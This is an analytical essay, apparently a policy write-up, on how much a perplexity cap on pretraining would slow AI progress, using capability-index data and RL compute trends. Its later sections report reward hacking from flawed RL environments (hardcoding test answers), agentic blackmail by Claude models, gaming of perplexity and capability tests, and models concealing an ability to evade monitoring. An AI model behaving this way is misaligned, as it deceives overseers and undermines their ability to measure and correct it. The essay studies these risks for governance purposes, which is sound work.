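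Jiqizhixin gives both numbers for seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026, enough to try Ivanov's equation on them.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
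| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The fitted gain at fixed log-perplexity is about 13 points a year, and each fall of 0.01 in log-perplexity is associated with a rise of about 4 points. Because the fit estimates three coefficients from seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly gain is wide, running from about −4 to 30, and includes both Ivanov's 6.9 and zero.

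In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) cites a METR graph that shows a recent trend of 29 AECI points a year for Anthropic's frontier. Dividing 13 by 29 gives about 45%. This is close to 52% but doesn't confirm much, because the interval is wide and dprkay has doubts about how METR drew its trend lines.

AECI is also better for tracking changes within one company than for comparing companies. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in public configurations, so Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may be partly due to that difference.

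### The companies sped up at different times

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. This could be read as an industry-wide change.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and concluded instead that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Its models began improving about twice as fast as before, overtook the rest, and so set the pace of the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and since their trend had been slightly steeper than OpenAI's to begin with, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

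nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't simply be large-scale RL for reasoning arriving there a year after it arrived at OpenAI. The popular alternative is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up AI research. nostalgebraist objects that each company sped up only once and by a similar factor, which would be a strange coincidence if the causes were so different.

A third explanation is also possible, because Anthropic's base models were improving over the same period. Their log-perplexity fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview fourteen months later. dprkay expects a large jump with Mythos, then a moderate acceleration from Anthropic using it internally. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fit METR's data quite well.

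Claude 3.7 Sonnet is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic adopted RL late, since AECI rose by 7.6 points in four months with no change in log-perplexity. But a modest amount of RL could have produced that gain, with large-scale RL following later. Distinguishing these explanations would require log-perplexity and capability scores for every Anthropic model between February 2025 and April 2026, and the amount of RL each received.

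Because the dates differ, a single frontier trend can be misleading for Ivanov's ratio. In 2024 the frontier mostly followed a company whose base models were not improving, and in 2026 it mostly follows one whose base models have been improving steadily. The share of progress at fixed log-perplexity could therefore change when a different company takes the lead, even if neither company changes how it works. An estimate of a cap's effect has to allow for this possible change.

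### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the best closed model on ECI. Epoch AI's September trend is 14 points a year, so that gap equals a little over four months of progress.

The best closed models have improved a lot since then. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about 17 points above Kimi K3's 157.3, or about a year of progress at Epoch's rates. Epoch's change of method probably explains only about a point of the gap. The gap in November is at most about 17 points, because developers may have released better open models since July.

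The closed developers are also further ahead than you can tell from their released models. Anthropic's November internal model scores 186.3 on AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That gap happens to equal Ivanov's estimate of one year's improvement at fixed log-perplexity.

Open models lag closed ones by around four months, so the open models in his sample match the capabilities of closed models from about September 2024 to March 2026. OpenAI made nearly all of the gains over that range before the break in its loss curve, mostly by improving what it did after pretraining, while open developers got roughly half of them from better base models and half from everything else.

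The difference makes sense if open developers started with weaker base models and had more to gain from pretraining, while OpenAI was having trouble scaling its own pretraining. In that case, Ivanov's 52% partly reflects what open developers had left to improve. Rerunning his regression on models from late 2026 and 2027 would show whether open developers follow the closed companies into faster pretraining progress. If they do, the share should fall.

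## How much would a perplexity cap slow AI progress?

Ivanov infers from his estimate that a perplexity cap "can at most halve the speed of AI progress", with an interval of 0.35x to 0.75x. These multiples are the speed that would remain under the cap, so the interval corresponds to a slowdown of 25% to 65%. He assumes that the open-weight result carries over to an industry under a cap, which he calls "far from given".

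"At most" is odd here, because half speed is the middle estimate and the interval extends down to about a third. Ivanov presumably means that developers would respond to a cap by working harder on post-training, so progress would not fall below the 52% he measured. Developers probably would work harder on it, but there are good reasons to expect post-training to slow once base models stop improving.

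### The arithmetic

The inference splits yearly progress at the open-weight frontier into two parts:

progress = gain at fixed perplexity + gain from falling perplexity

13.3 = 6.9 + 6.4

A cap that froze every base model would eliminate the 6.4 ECI points a year that come from better base models. Models would then gain 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the total 13.3.

A gain of 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, takes 1.5 years at the full rate and 2.9 years under the cap, a delay of about 17 months. The capped time is 2.0 years at one end of Ivanov's interval and 4.3 years at the other, so the delay could be anywhere from six months to nearly three years.

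The 52% also depends on how fast base models would have improved without a cap. If log-perplexity fell twice as fast, and each unit of improvement still added the same number of points, the second part would be 12.8 instead of 6.4.

| Pace of pretraining progress without a cap | Total points a year | Share left under a cap | Time to gain 20 points without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 100% | 2.9 years |
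| As in Ivanov's sample | 13.3 | 52% | 1.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 19.7 | 35% | 1.0 year |
| Four times as fast | 32.5 | 21% | 0.6 years |

Under the cap, gaining the 20 points takes 2.9 years in every row. A cap is most valuable when pretraining is about to speed up, which Pachocki expects. The effect in the last row is probably too large, because OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen much faster in 2026 without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

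The 6.4 points a year is uncertain because it comes from a subtraction that mixes two groups of models. If falling log-perplexity accounted for 9 of the record-setters' 13.3 points a year, only 4.3 would remain under a cap. That is 32% of the previous rate, and gaining 20 points would take 4.7 years.

### Would developers speed up post-training?

A developer that could no longer improve its base models would have money, chips and researchers to spare, and it might make up much of the lost progress by putting them all into post-training.

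For chips, the worry is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies have already moved most of them. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites SemiAnalysis estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training, including RL, rose from 5% to 55%. (The figures for the later quarters are projections.)

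Moving the whole 7% to post-training would therefore give post-training only about 13% more compute. Anthropic's spending on compute grows by that much in roughly a month. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending triples each year.

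Suppose, generously, that growth in compute explained all of the 6.9 points. With compute quadrupling each year, every doubling would be worth about 3.5 points, and 13% more compute would add about 0.6 points, but only once. To replace the lost 6.4 points every year, the developer would have to increase its post-training compute more than fourteenfold each year instead of fourfold.

The SemiAnalysis figure may not count every experiment that goes into better pretraining, so a cap could free more compute than estimated. But on these assumptions, even doubling post-training compute would add only 3.5 points, or about six months of progress at the capped rate.

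Money could also buy more training tasks. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis analysts expected the labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026 and said that a single high-quality software engineering task for RL could cost more than $10,000. At $10,000 each, an extra $1 billion would buy 100,000 tasks. Lambert puts the scale of current RL on agents at about a million environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. The extra tasks would therefore be a useful but modest addition, at least if they were no better than the old ones.

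The effect of reassigning researchers is harder to estimate, because the companies don't publish how many work on each stage. An experienced pretraining team might find improvements to RL that no amount of extra compute would produce. If moving that team to post-training made progress there 50% faster, models would gain 10.35 points a year under the cap, or 78% of the old rate. Post-training progress would have to become 93% faster to cancel the cap's effect completely. Reassigning staff seems unlikely to achieve that alone, given how much attention RL already gets.

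Some of the pretraining team would also remain useful in their current jobs, because better pretraining can make a base model of the permitted strength smaller and cheaper to run. Much of the time in RL goes to generating attempts at tasks, so halving the cost of running the model roughly doubles the number of attempts a developer can afford. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that capped labs would turn to smaller, cheaper base models with very intense RL, and might even slip next-token prediction into the RL stage.

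Ivanov's 6.9 points already include some of this effect, because models with equal log-perplexity have become smaller and cheaper over time. A cap would make developers pursue it more deliberately, and they apparently have a lot of room to do so. 机器之心 also quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Outsiders had usually guessed higher.

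### RL depends on what the base model can already do

A frozen base model would make some of this effort less productive, because RL needs occasional successes to learn from.

*Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) shows how strongly this affects a real training run. It studies RL on the base model of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 30 competition problems from AIME 2025. Noukhovitch labelled a problem "hard" if the model failed it 32 times out of 32 before RL, and divided the rest evenly into "medium" and "easy". The model's success rates before RL were 0% on the hard problems, 3.8% on the medium ones and 22.7% on the easy ones.

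The average score rose during training, but most of the gain came from the easy problems. For most of the hard ones, the model had no success in 32 attempts either before or after training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more.

A better base model changes which problems fall into each group. Suppose the old base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a new one solves it once in 100. If the developer runs 16 attempts at the problem during RL, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% with the old model and 15% with the new one. Reaching 15% with the old model would take about 160 attempts, so on problems like this, a developer with a frozen base model needs about ten times as many attempts to get each success that RL can learn from.

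This result comes from only a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 questions, and the problems that matter at the frontier are different. It does agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the best scores after post-training rise fairly consistently with pretraining compute. But Noukhovitch proposes a training method, Never Give Up, to overcome the effect. Developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to work on such methods, and to build sequences of tasks that lead from problems the model can solve to ones it can't.

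If stronger base models benefit more from RL, the leading companies' current base models benefit more than most of those in Ivanov's sample. A cap would keep them at that higher level, so their post-training gains might start above 6.9 points a year. Without a cap, the base models would keep improving, so the gains would be higher still.

### Would the gains run out?

How quickly returns diminish probably matters more than the starting rate, especially if the cap lasts for years. The table shows total gains under the cap if post-training continues at a steady pace, and if the yearly gain halves each year, as in a version of the earlier ceiling example. The percentages are shares of the gain without a cap.

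| Length of cap | Gain without a cap | Steady post-training | Post-training gain halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.3 | 6.9 (52%) | 6.9 (52%) |
| 2 years | 26.6 | 13.8 (52%) | 10.4 (39%) |
| 3 years | 39.9 | 20.7 (52%) | 12.1 (30%) |

In the last column, models never gain 20 points, because their total gain levels off just below 13.8. Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. We can't tell from the trend up to July 2026, because developers were still increasing the amount of RL from a very low level.

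In Lambert's comparison of individual models, RL grew from about 0.14 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to about 7.1 million for Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026. That is a fiftyfold increase in 21 months, on faster chips. RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam. Lambert estimates that it took about four times as many for Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November.

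At these levels, further large increases in RL multiply the cost of the whole training run, as Ord warned. This is the best reason to expect the 6.9 points to shrink with or without a cap, though a cap would leave developers with fewer alternatives.

RL's low efficiency alone is a weaker reason to expect its returns to diminish faster than pretraining's. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. If that gap stayed constant, RL would be expensive, but its returns wouldn't necessarily diminish faster. They would if the gap grew during training. That could easily happen, since harder tasks tend to take longer, and a task that takes ten times as long gives a tenth as many results per hour.

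### Gains borrowed from better base models

A universal cap would also reduce what open-weight developers gain by distilling closed models. If that lowered the yearly gain from 6.9 to 5.4 points, as in the earlier example, gaining 20 points would take 3.7 years.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies has an advantage even if China doesn't join, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill from, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

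Their argument bears on another weakness of the 52%. A cap stops only the developers who have reached it from improving their base models, so those behind can continue. In November the best closed model was at most about 17 ECI points ahead of the best open one. If the leader slowed to 6.9 points a year and open developers continued at 13.3, they would close a 17-point gap in about 2.7 years, unless they reached the limit first. If open developers depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down too and the gap would last longer.

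Distillation doesn't always require a better-pretrained teacher. In one technique, which Lambert says DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models, among others, use, the developer trains several specialists from one fine-tuned model, for example in mathematics and coding. The developer then trains a single model to combine their skills, using the specialists' feedback on that model's own answers. The specialists can all share one base model, so a perplexity cap would not prevent this kind of distillation.

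### A cap has no effect until developers reach it

All of these figures describe progress after base models have stopped improving. When that would happen depends on where the limit is set, and Pachocki hasn't proposed a level. Suppose it were 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, the upper end of the range where he expects further transformative abilities.

OpenAI's unreleased model is at 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain estimated (0.156 a year), but would need almost a year and a half at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year. A limit of 0.70 could therefore bind early in 2027 or not until 2028.

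A cap would slow progress less if developers took time to reach it. If developers agreed to a two-year cap and took six months to reach it, they would gain 6.65 points in those six months and 10.35 in the remaining eighteen. The total of 17 points is 64% of what they would have gained without a cap, compared with 52% in Ivanov's calculation.

An agreement could also change how soon companies reach the limit. A company that expected to stop at 0.70 might hurry to get there, because it could then spend the whole period of the cap post-training its best permitted base model. Or it might see little point in an expensive pretraining run that would reach the limit within weeks.

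Delaying pretraining takes effect sooner than a perplexity cap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. At the rate of progress that Ivanov's calculation attributes to better base models, a six-week delay amounts to about 0.7 ECI points. The effect on a particular company's release schedule could be larger or smaller, since new base models come out at intervals rather than continuously.

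### What happens when the cap is lifted?

Pretraining research would continue under a cap. In its response to the proposal, Anthropic warns that labs could spend the time before the limit changes finding better ways to train models, as Lorica notes. The improvements would accumulate, and a developer could use them all in its first large run after the change.

Under a two-year cap with steady post-training, models would gain 13.8 points instead of 26.6. The 12.8-point shortfall is nearly a year of progress at the open-weight frontier. If researchers still found every pretraining improvement they would have found without the cap, the first model released after the cap could recover most of the shortfall at once. If they found only half as much, the jump would be about 6.4 points.

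Something similar may already have happened by accident. The LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining for two years. If so, the steep fall in its log-perplexity in 2026 shows how quickly a company can use accumulated improvements.

Developers could prepare only so much, because methods that help small models sometimes fail in large ones, and a company that kept to the cap couldn't train a model beyond it to check. But it could test a method by measuring how much compute it needed to reach the permitted level. If a new method got there with a tenth of the previous compute, the company would have a fair idea of what that method could do with the full amount.

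A jump like this would be a problem for safety, because the largest change in capability would come just after developers had satisfied themselves that they could monitor the previous models. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits could reduce the problem if the limits were close together. Moving the limit from 0.70 to 0.68, for example, would allow only about six weeks of pretraining progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Developers would then have to meet the next condition before using the rest of what they had learned. A single distant limit, or a cap that expired, would not provide this protection.

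### Is half speed slow enough?

Ivanov thinks that even if a cap only halves the pace of AI progress, that is better than doing nothing and "may even be the right amount of slowdown". He doesn't say what would make it the right amount.

How much the slowdown helps depends on what people do with the extra time. Suppose a dangerous ability is 20 ECI points away, so that models reach it in 1.5 years without a cap and in 2.9 with one. If researchers need two years to develop adequate monitoring, the cap gives them enough time. If they need one year, they would be ready without it, and if they need four, it doesn't delay the ability long enough. Keeping the cap until monitoring is good enough doesn't solve this problem, because post-training can give models the dangerous ability while the cap is still in force.

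The contrary view is that a cap that leaves half of progress unrestricted is too weak. Westover and Sheffield (2026) don't discuss perplexity caps in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but they want restrictions that substantially slow AI progress even when companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid them. They would rather restrict some work that doesn't advance AI than exempt work that does. A perplexity cap would probably not meet this standard, because it exempts all post-training, so companies could continue that work without relabeling it.

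*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a much broader limit, on the share of a company's compute that goes to any work that makes AI more capable, including experiments, training and the internal use of models for research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. RL and pretraining both count towards the limit, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving compute from one to the other.

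This might not slow progress by more than half. A company whose total compute quadrupled each year would regain its original amount of capabilities compute in about ten months, even if only 20% of its compute went to capabilities. But it would still have less than a third of what it would have had without the restriction, and the restriction would take effect as soon as the company reallocated its chips.

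A reasonable guess is that AI would progress at half speed for the first year after developers reach a perplexity cap, though my reading of the evidence is a poor substitute for a trial.

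## What would a limit have to measure to cover gains made after pretraining?

To cover gains made after pretraining, a limit would have to include a measurement of the finished model. An index of overall capability would capture those gains best, but it depends on how hard the testers try and on a steady supply of new tests. Perplexity largely avoids both problems, so there is a good case for using the two together. Kaplan, who has published the most detailed criticism of perplexity as a limit, would still track it.

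### Kaplan's objections

Ivanov tested Kaplan's first objection, that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in RL. A limit based on that loss could therefore stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

He also thinks developers could change how they train, at almost no cost, to make their loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post.

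Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model can be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero and the model assigns that token zero probability.

A tiny probability has a similar effect. Suppose one token in 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each such token a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That adds 0.23 to its log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 on OpenAI's scale, where the groundbreaking mathematics began, would then score 0.99, the same as GPT-3.5. It could still produce the same mathematics without using the letter Z.

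High perplexity therefore doesn't prove low capability. This would matter under a limit, because developers would want their models to have high perplexity. It matters little while developers use perplexity to show progress, because they want a low number, which is hard to fake on new text.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious cases by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little more to bring out abilities the company had hidden. In Ivanov's example, a short training run on ordinary text would probably restore the letter Z and bring the perplexity back down. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming.

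### Would more RL make models less safe?

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. If he is right, a perplexity cap could slow progress but leave models less trustworthy at any given level of capability.

The risk comes from RL environments with flawed scoring, because training rewards whatever exploits the flaw. For example, a coding environment might check a program with a few fixed tests, which a model can pass by writing the expected answers into the program. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model may then use the same trick in real work, or may generalize from it to different and possibly more dangerous behaviour.

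凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic checks environments before training on them. In April, it wrote that these checks had found numerous problems, which it fixed, but that it hadn't measured how well the checks worked and knew they had missed some bad environments.

When there are thousands of environments, even good checks will miss some flawed ones. If 2% of 5,000 environments were flawed and the checks caught 90% of those, the model would still train in 10 flawed environments. If a developer doubled its RL environments to make up for a cap, that number would rise to 20 unless it also improved the checks.

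Researchers outside Anthropic have reached a similar diagnosis. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes most current misalignment to poor incentives in RL, particularly on tasks that are hard to check. It considers the behaviour a sign of serious problems, but doesn't interpret it as intentional sabotage or the pursuit of a coherent hidden goal.

But pretraining can also cause misalignment. Anthropic believes that blackmail by Claude models acting as agents came from pretraining and that post-training didn't suppress it enough, so doing less post-training would not have prevented it.

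According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial and says there is no firm science of alignment yet. His caution is appropriate, because the evidence shows that flawed environments can teach bad behaviour but doesn't show that RL is riskier than pretraining for the same gain in capability. Testing whether it is riskier would require comparing two equally capable models, one with a stronger base model and the other with more RL.

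Researchers are only beginning to make measurements of this kind. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published the day before Kaplan's post, introduces a method for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more or less common. According to the paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, qualitative arguments currently dominate the discussion.

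### What would the other measures register?

Alongside loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would also keep working with outside evaluators who audit what developers do. Pachocki hasn't specified his "other measurements", so we can't say what they would detect.

The table also includes compute allocation, which Anthropic proposed in September. The last column gives the earliest point at which developers or regulators could learn something useful from each measure.

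| Measure | Does it register gains at fixed perplexity? | Earliest useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | No | During pretraining |
| Overall capability | Yes | During post-training |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Only gains that help a model hide what it does | During post-training |
| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, if they make the model more useful to researchers | After researchers have used the model for a while |
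| Compute allocation | Only the effort spent on them | Before training |

#### Overall capability

Ivanov measured the gains at fixed perplexity in points on ECI, Epoch AI's index, so a limit based on ECI would cover them by definition. ECI also reflected the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat. Ho and colleagues report that their method can detect rapid accelerations, which a limit would need it to do.

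The first weakness is that benchmarks become less able to distinguish between models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. That left less than three percentage points to measure improvement after GPT-4.1, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

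Adding harder tests can keep an index useful despite this, but someone has to keep making them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports their estimate that the time horizon of AI agents doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, if a new test used tasks ten times as long as the best agents' current time horizon, agents would pass half of it within about twelve months.

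Developers would also have to agree on whose index to use. Anthropic built its internal version, the AECI, from Epoch AI's code, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Other companies could check a limit stated in public ECI points but not one stated in AECI points, though any developer can train for public tests. An outside body with its own private tests would avoid both problems, but it would need money and access to unreleased models.

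Because Epoch refits its scores, an agreement would also have to name a fixed version of the index. Otherwise a model could cross the limit, or drop back below it, without anyone changing the model.

#### How hard do the testers try?

A benchmark score shows what testers managed to get out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. Companies currently have a strong incentive to give a model tools, good instructions and time to reason, because high scores attract customers. A company close to a limit would have the opposite incentive, and could get a lower score just by testing carelessly.

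This problem affects many safety policies besides a perplexity limit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments that call for certain precautions when tests give certain results. In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy pointed out that such policies need accurate evaluations, and argued that capability evaluations were not on track to meet that need.

Measuring perplexity requires much less of the tester, because there is no prompt to improve or tool to leave out. Testers still need a way to catch a model that a developer has altered to score badly.

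#### Ability to evade monitoring

This measure is closest to Pachocki's purpose, since he wants developers to wait until they can understand and monitor their models. It would miss much of the progress at fixed perplexity, because RL can make a model better at mathematics without making it better at hiding what it does. But if the aim is to keep models monitorable, missing those gains is acceptable.

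Its weakness is that a model good at concealment might conceal that too. Anthropic partly relies on a different kind of evidence. In the April report, it argued that its earlier models couldn't reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across so much use, so warning signs would have appeared. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because capability had jumped more than between previous releases, so the argument is weaker after large jumps, when a limit would matter most.

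#### The speed-up of AI research

A measure of how much AI accelerates AI research would capture gains from any source, including better tools around the model, and it tracks the ability Pachocki and Kaplan worry about most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The compute figures would show a shift from pretraining to RL, but not how much capability the shift added.

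The speed-up can be measured only after researchers have used the model, and by then it has already helped them. The measurement is also hard to interpret, because output can also rise when the company hires more people or buys more chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is in practice. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A limit based on such a measure would often depend on judgements that outsiders couldn't check.

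#### Outside access

The other measures depend on access to the models, though access alone doesn't measure anything. If developers test only the models they release, they miss any progress in the ones they keep for internal use. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could look for gains after pretraining wherever they appeared, but METR's experience suggests that they might not be able to publish their findings.

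Access would also help enforce a waiting period that Amodei proposes and Kaplan thinks would fit well with these measures. After training a new model that could advance the frontier, developers would wait before using it to build stronger AI. The wait applies to the finished model, regardless of whether its abilities came from pretraining or RL. A capability index could help with deciding which models are strong enough for the rule to apply, which would still be necessary.

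### Why keep perplexity?

Developers can use perplexity to forecast a model's strength during pretraining, which gives them an earlier warning than any test of the finished model. They could therefore stop at an agreed limit before they had a capable model to withhold.

Perplexity also changes continuously, and it still reflects small improvements after benchmarks are saturated. According to KIberblick's summary of Pachocki's case, it has been the same measure for years.

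The unknown floor is a complication. As models approached it, developers would need to put successive limits closer together, without knowing exactly how close.

The advantage over a limit on training compute grows with time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a model that would once have needed 9 × 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

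In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Another METR staff member, speaking personally, isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right metric but considers it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater compute efficiency.

OpenAI has also found that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, so it ties its proposed limits to progress in monitoring.

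A rule that tracks only one stage of development can become outdated when progress at another speeds up, which is another reason not to replace perplexity with a measure of post-training alone. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. Within about a year, OpenAI's pretraining had sped up again.

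A rule that uses several measures could require a developer to stop only when its model exceeds every limit, or as soon as it exceeds any one. Under the first version, a developer could continue by staying within a single limit, so Ivanov's model without the letter Z would always pass. Under the second, inflating perplexity would not help once the model scored too high on the capability index. This stricter version would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it would make gaming any one measure much less worthwhile.

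### Why one test at release isn't enough

A model can test below a limit at release and exceed it a few months later, after more post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL. A regulator who had tested GPT-4o in May 2024 and permanently approved its base model would have had no say over the later models built on it.

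Better testing at release would help only partly. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about that model's launch, suggests that the UK's AI Safety Institute had only very shallow access when it tested the model. It warns that users might later draw out dangerous capabilities that such testers couldn't, because users have far more time and can apply techniques that don't exist yet. Deeper access would have let the institute try more of the techniques available in 2024, but not later ones.

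One response is to leave a margin below the limit. Suppose the limit is 160 ECI points and a model scores 155. If post-training continued to add 6.9 points a year, the model would reach the limit in about nine months, so its approval should expire before then. That rate is only a rough guide, since it comes from comparing different models, and a developer could exceed it with a single good update. Developers should therefore also have to repeat the test after any substantial post-training or increase in the computation a model may use per question.

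This can work for closed models because the developer controls every copy, so it can test an upgrade before releasing it and withdraw a model that turns out to be too capable. Fixed log-perplexity is also useful for deciding when to test again. If a model has a strong base but mediocre test scores, later post-training may improve it a lot, and a regulator could schedule the next test sooner.

With open-weight models, the test at release has to cover anything people may later do with the parameters. Testers could fine-tune the model with the best methods available and then add a margin for better ones. For five years at 6.9 points a year, that margin would be 34.5 points, far more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A margin that size is probably too large, because gains from one base model are likely to shrink over time, but nobody knows by how much. If the margin proves too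 small, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.
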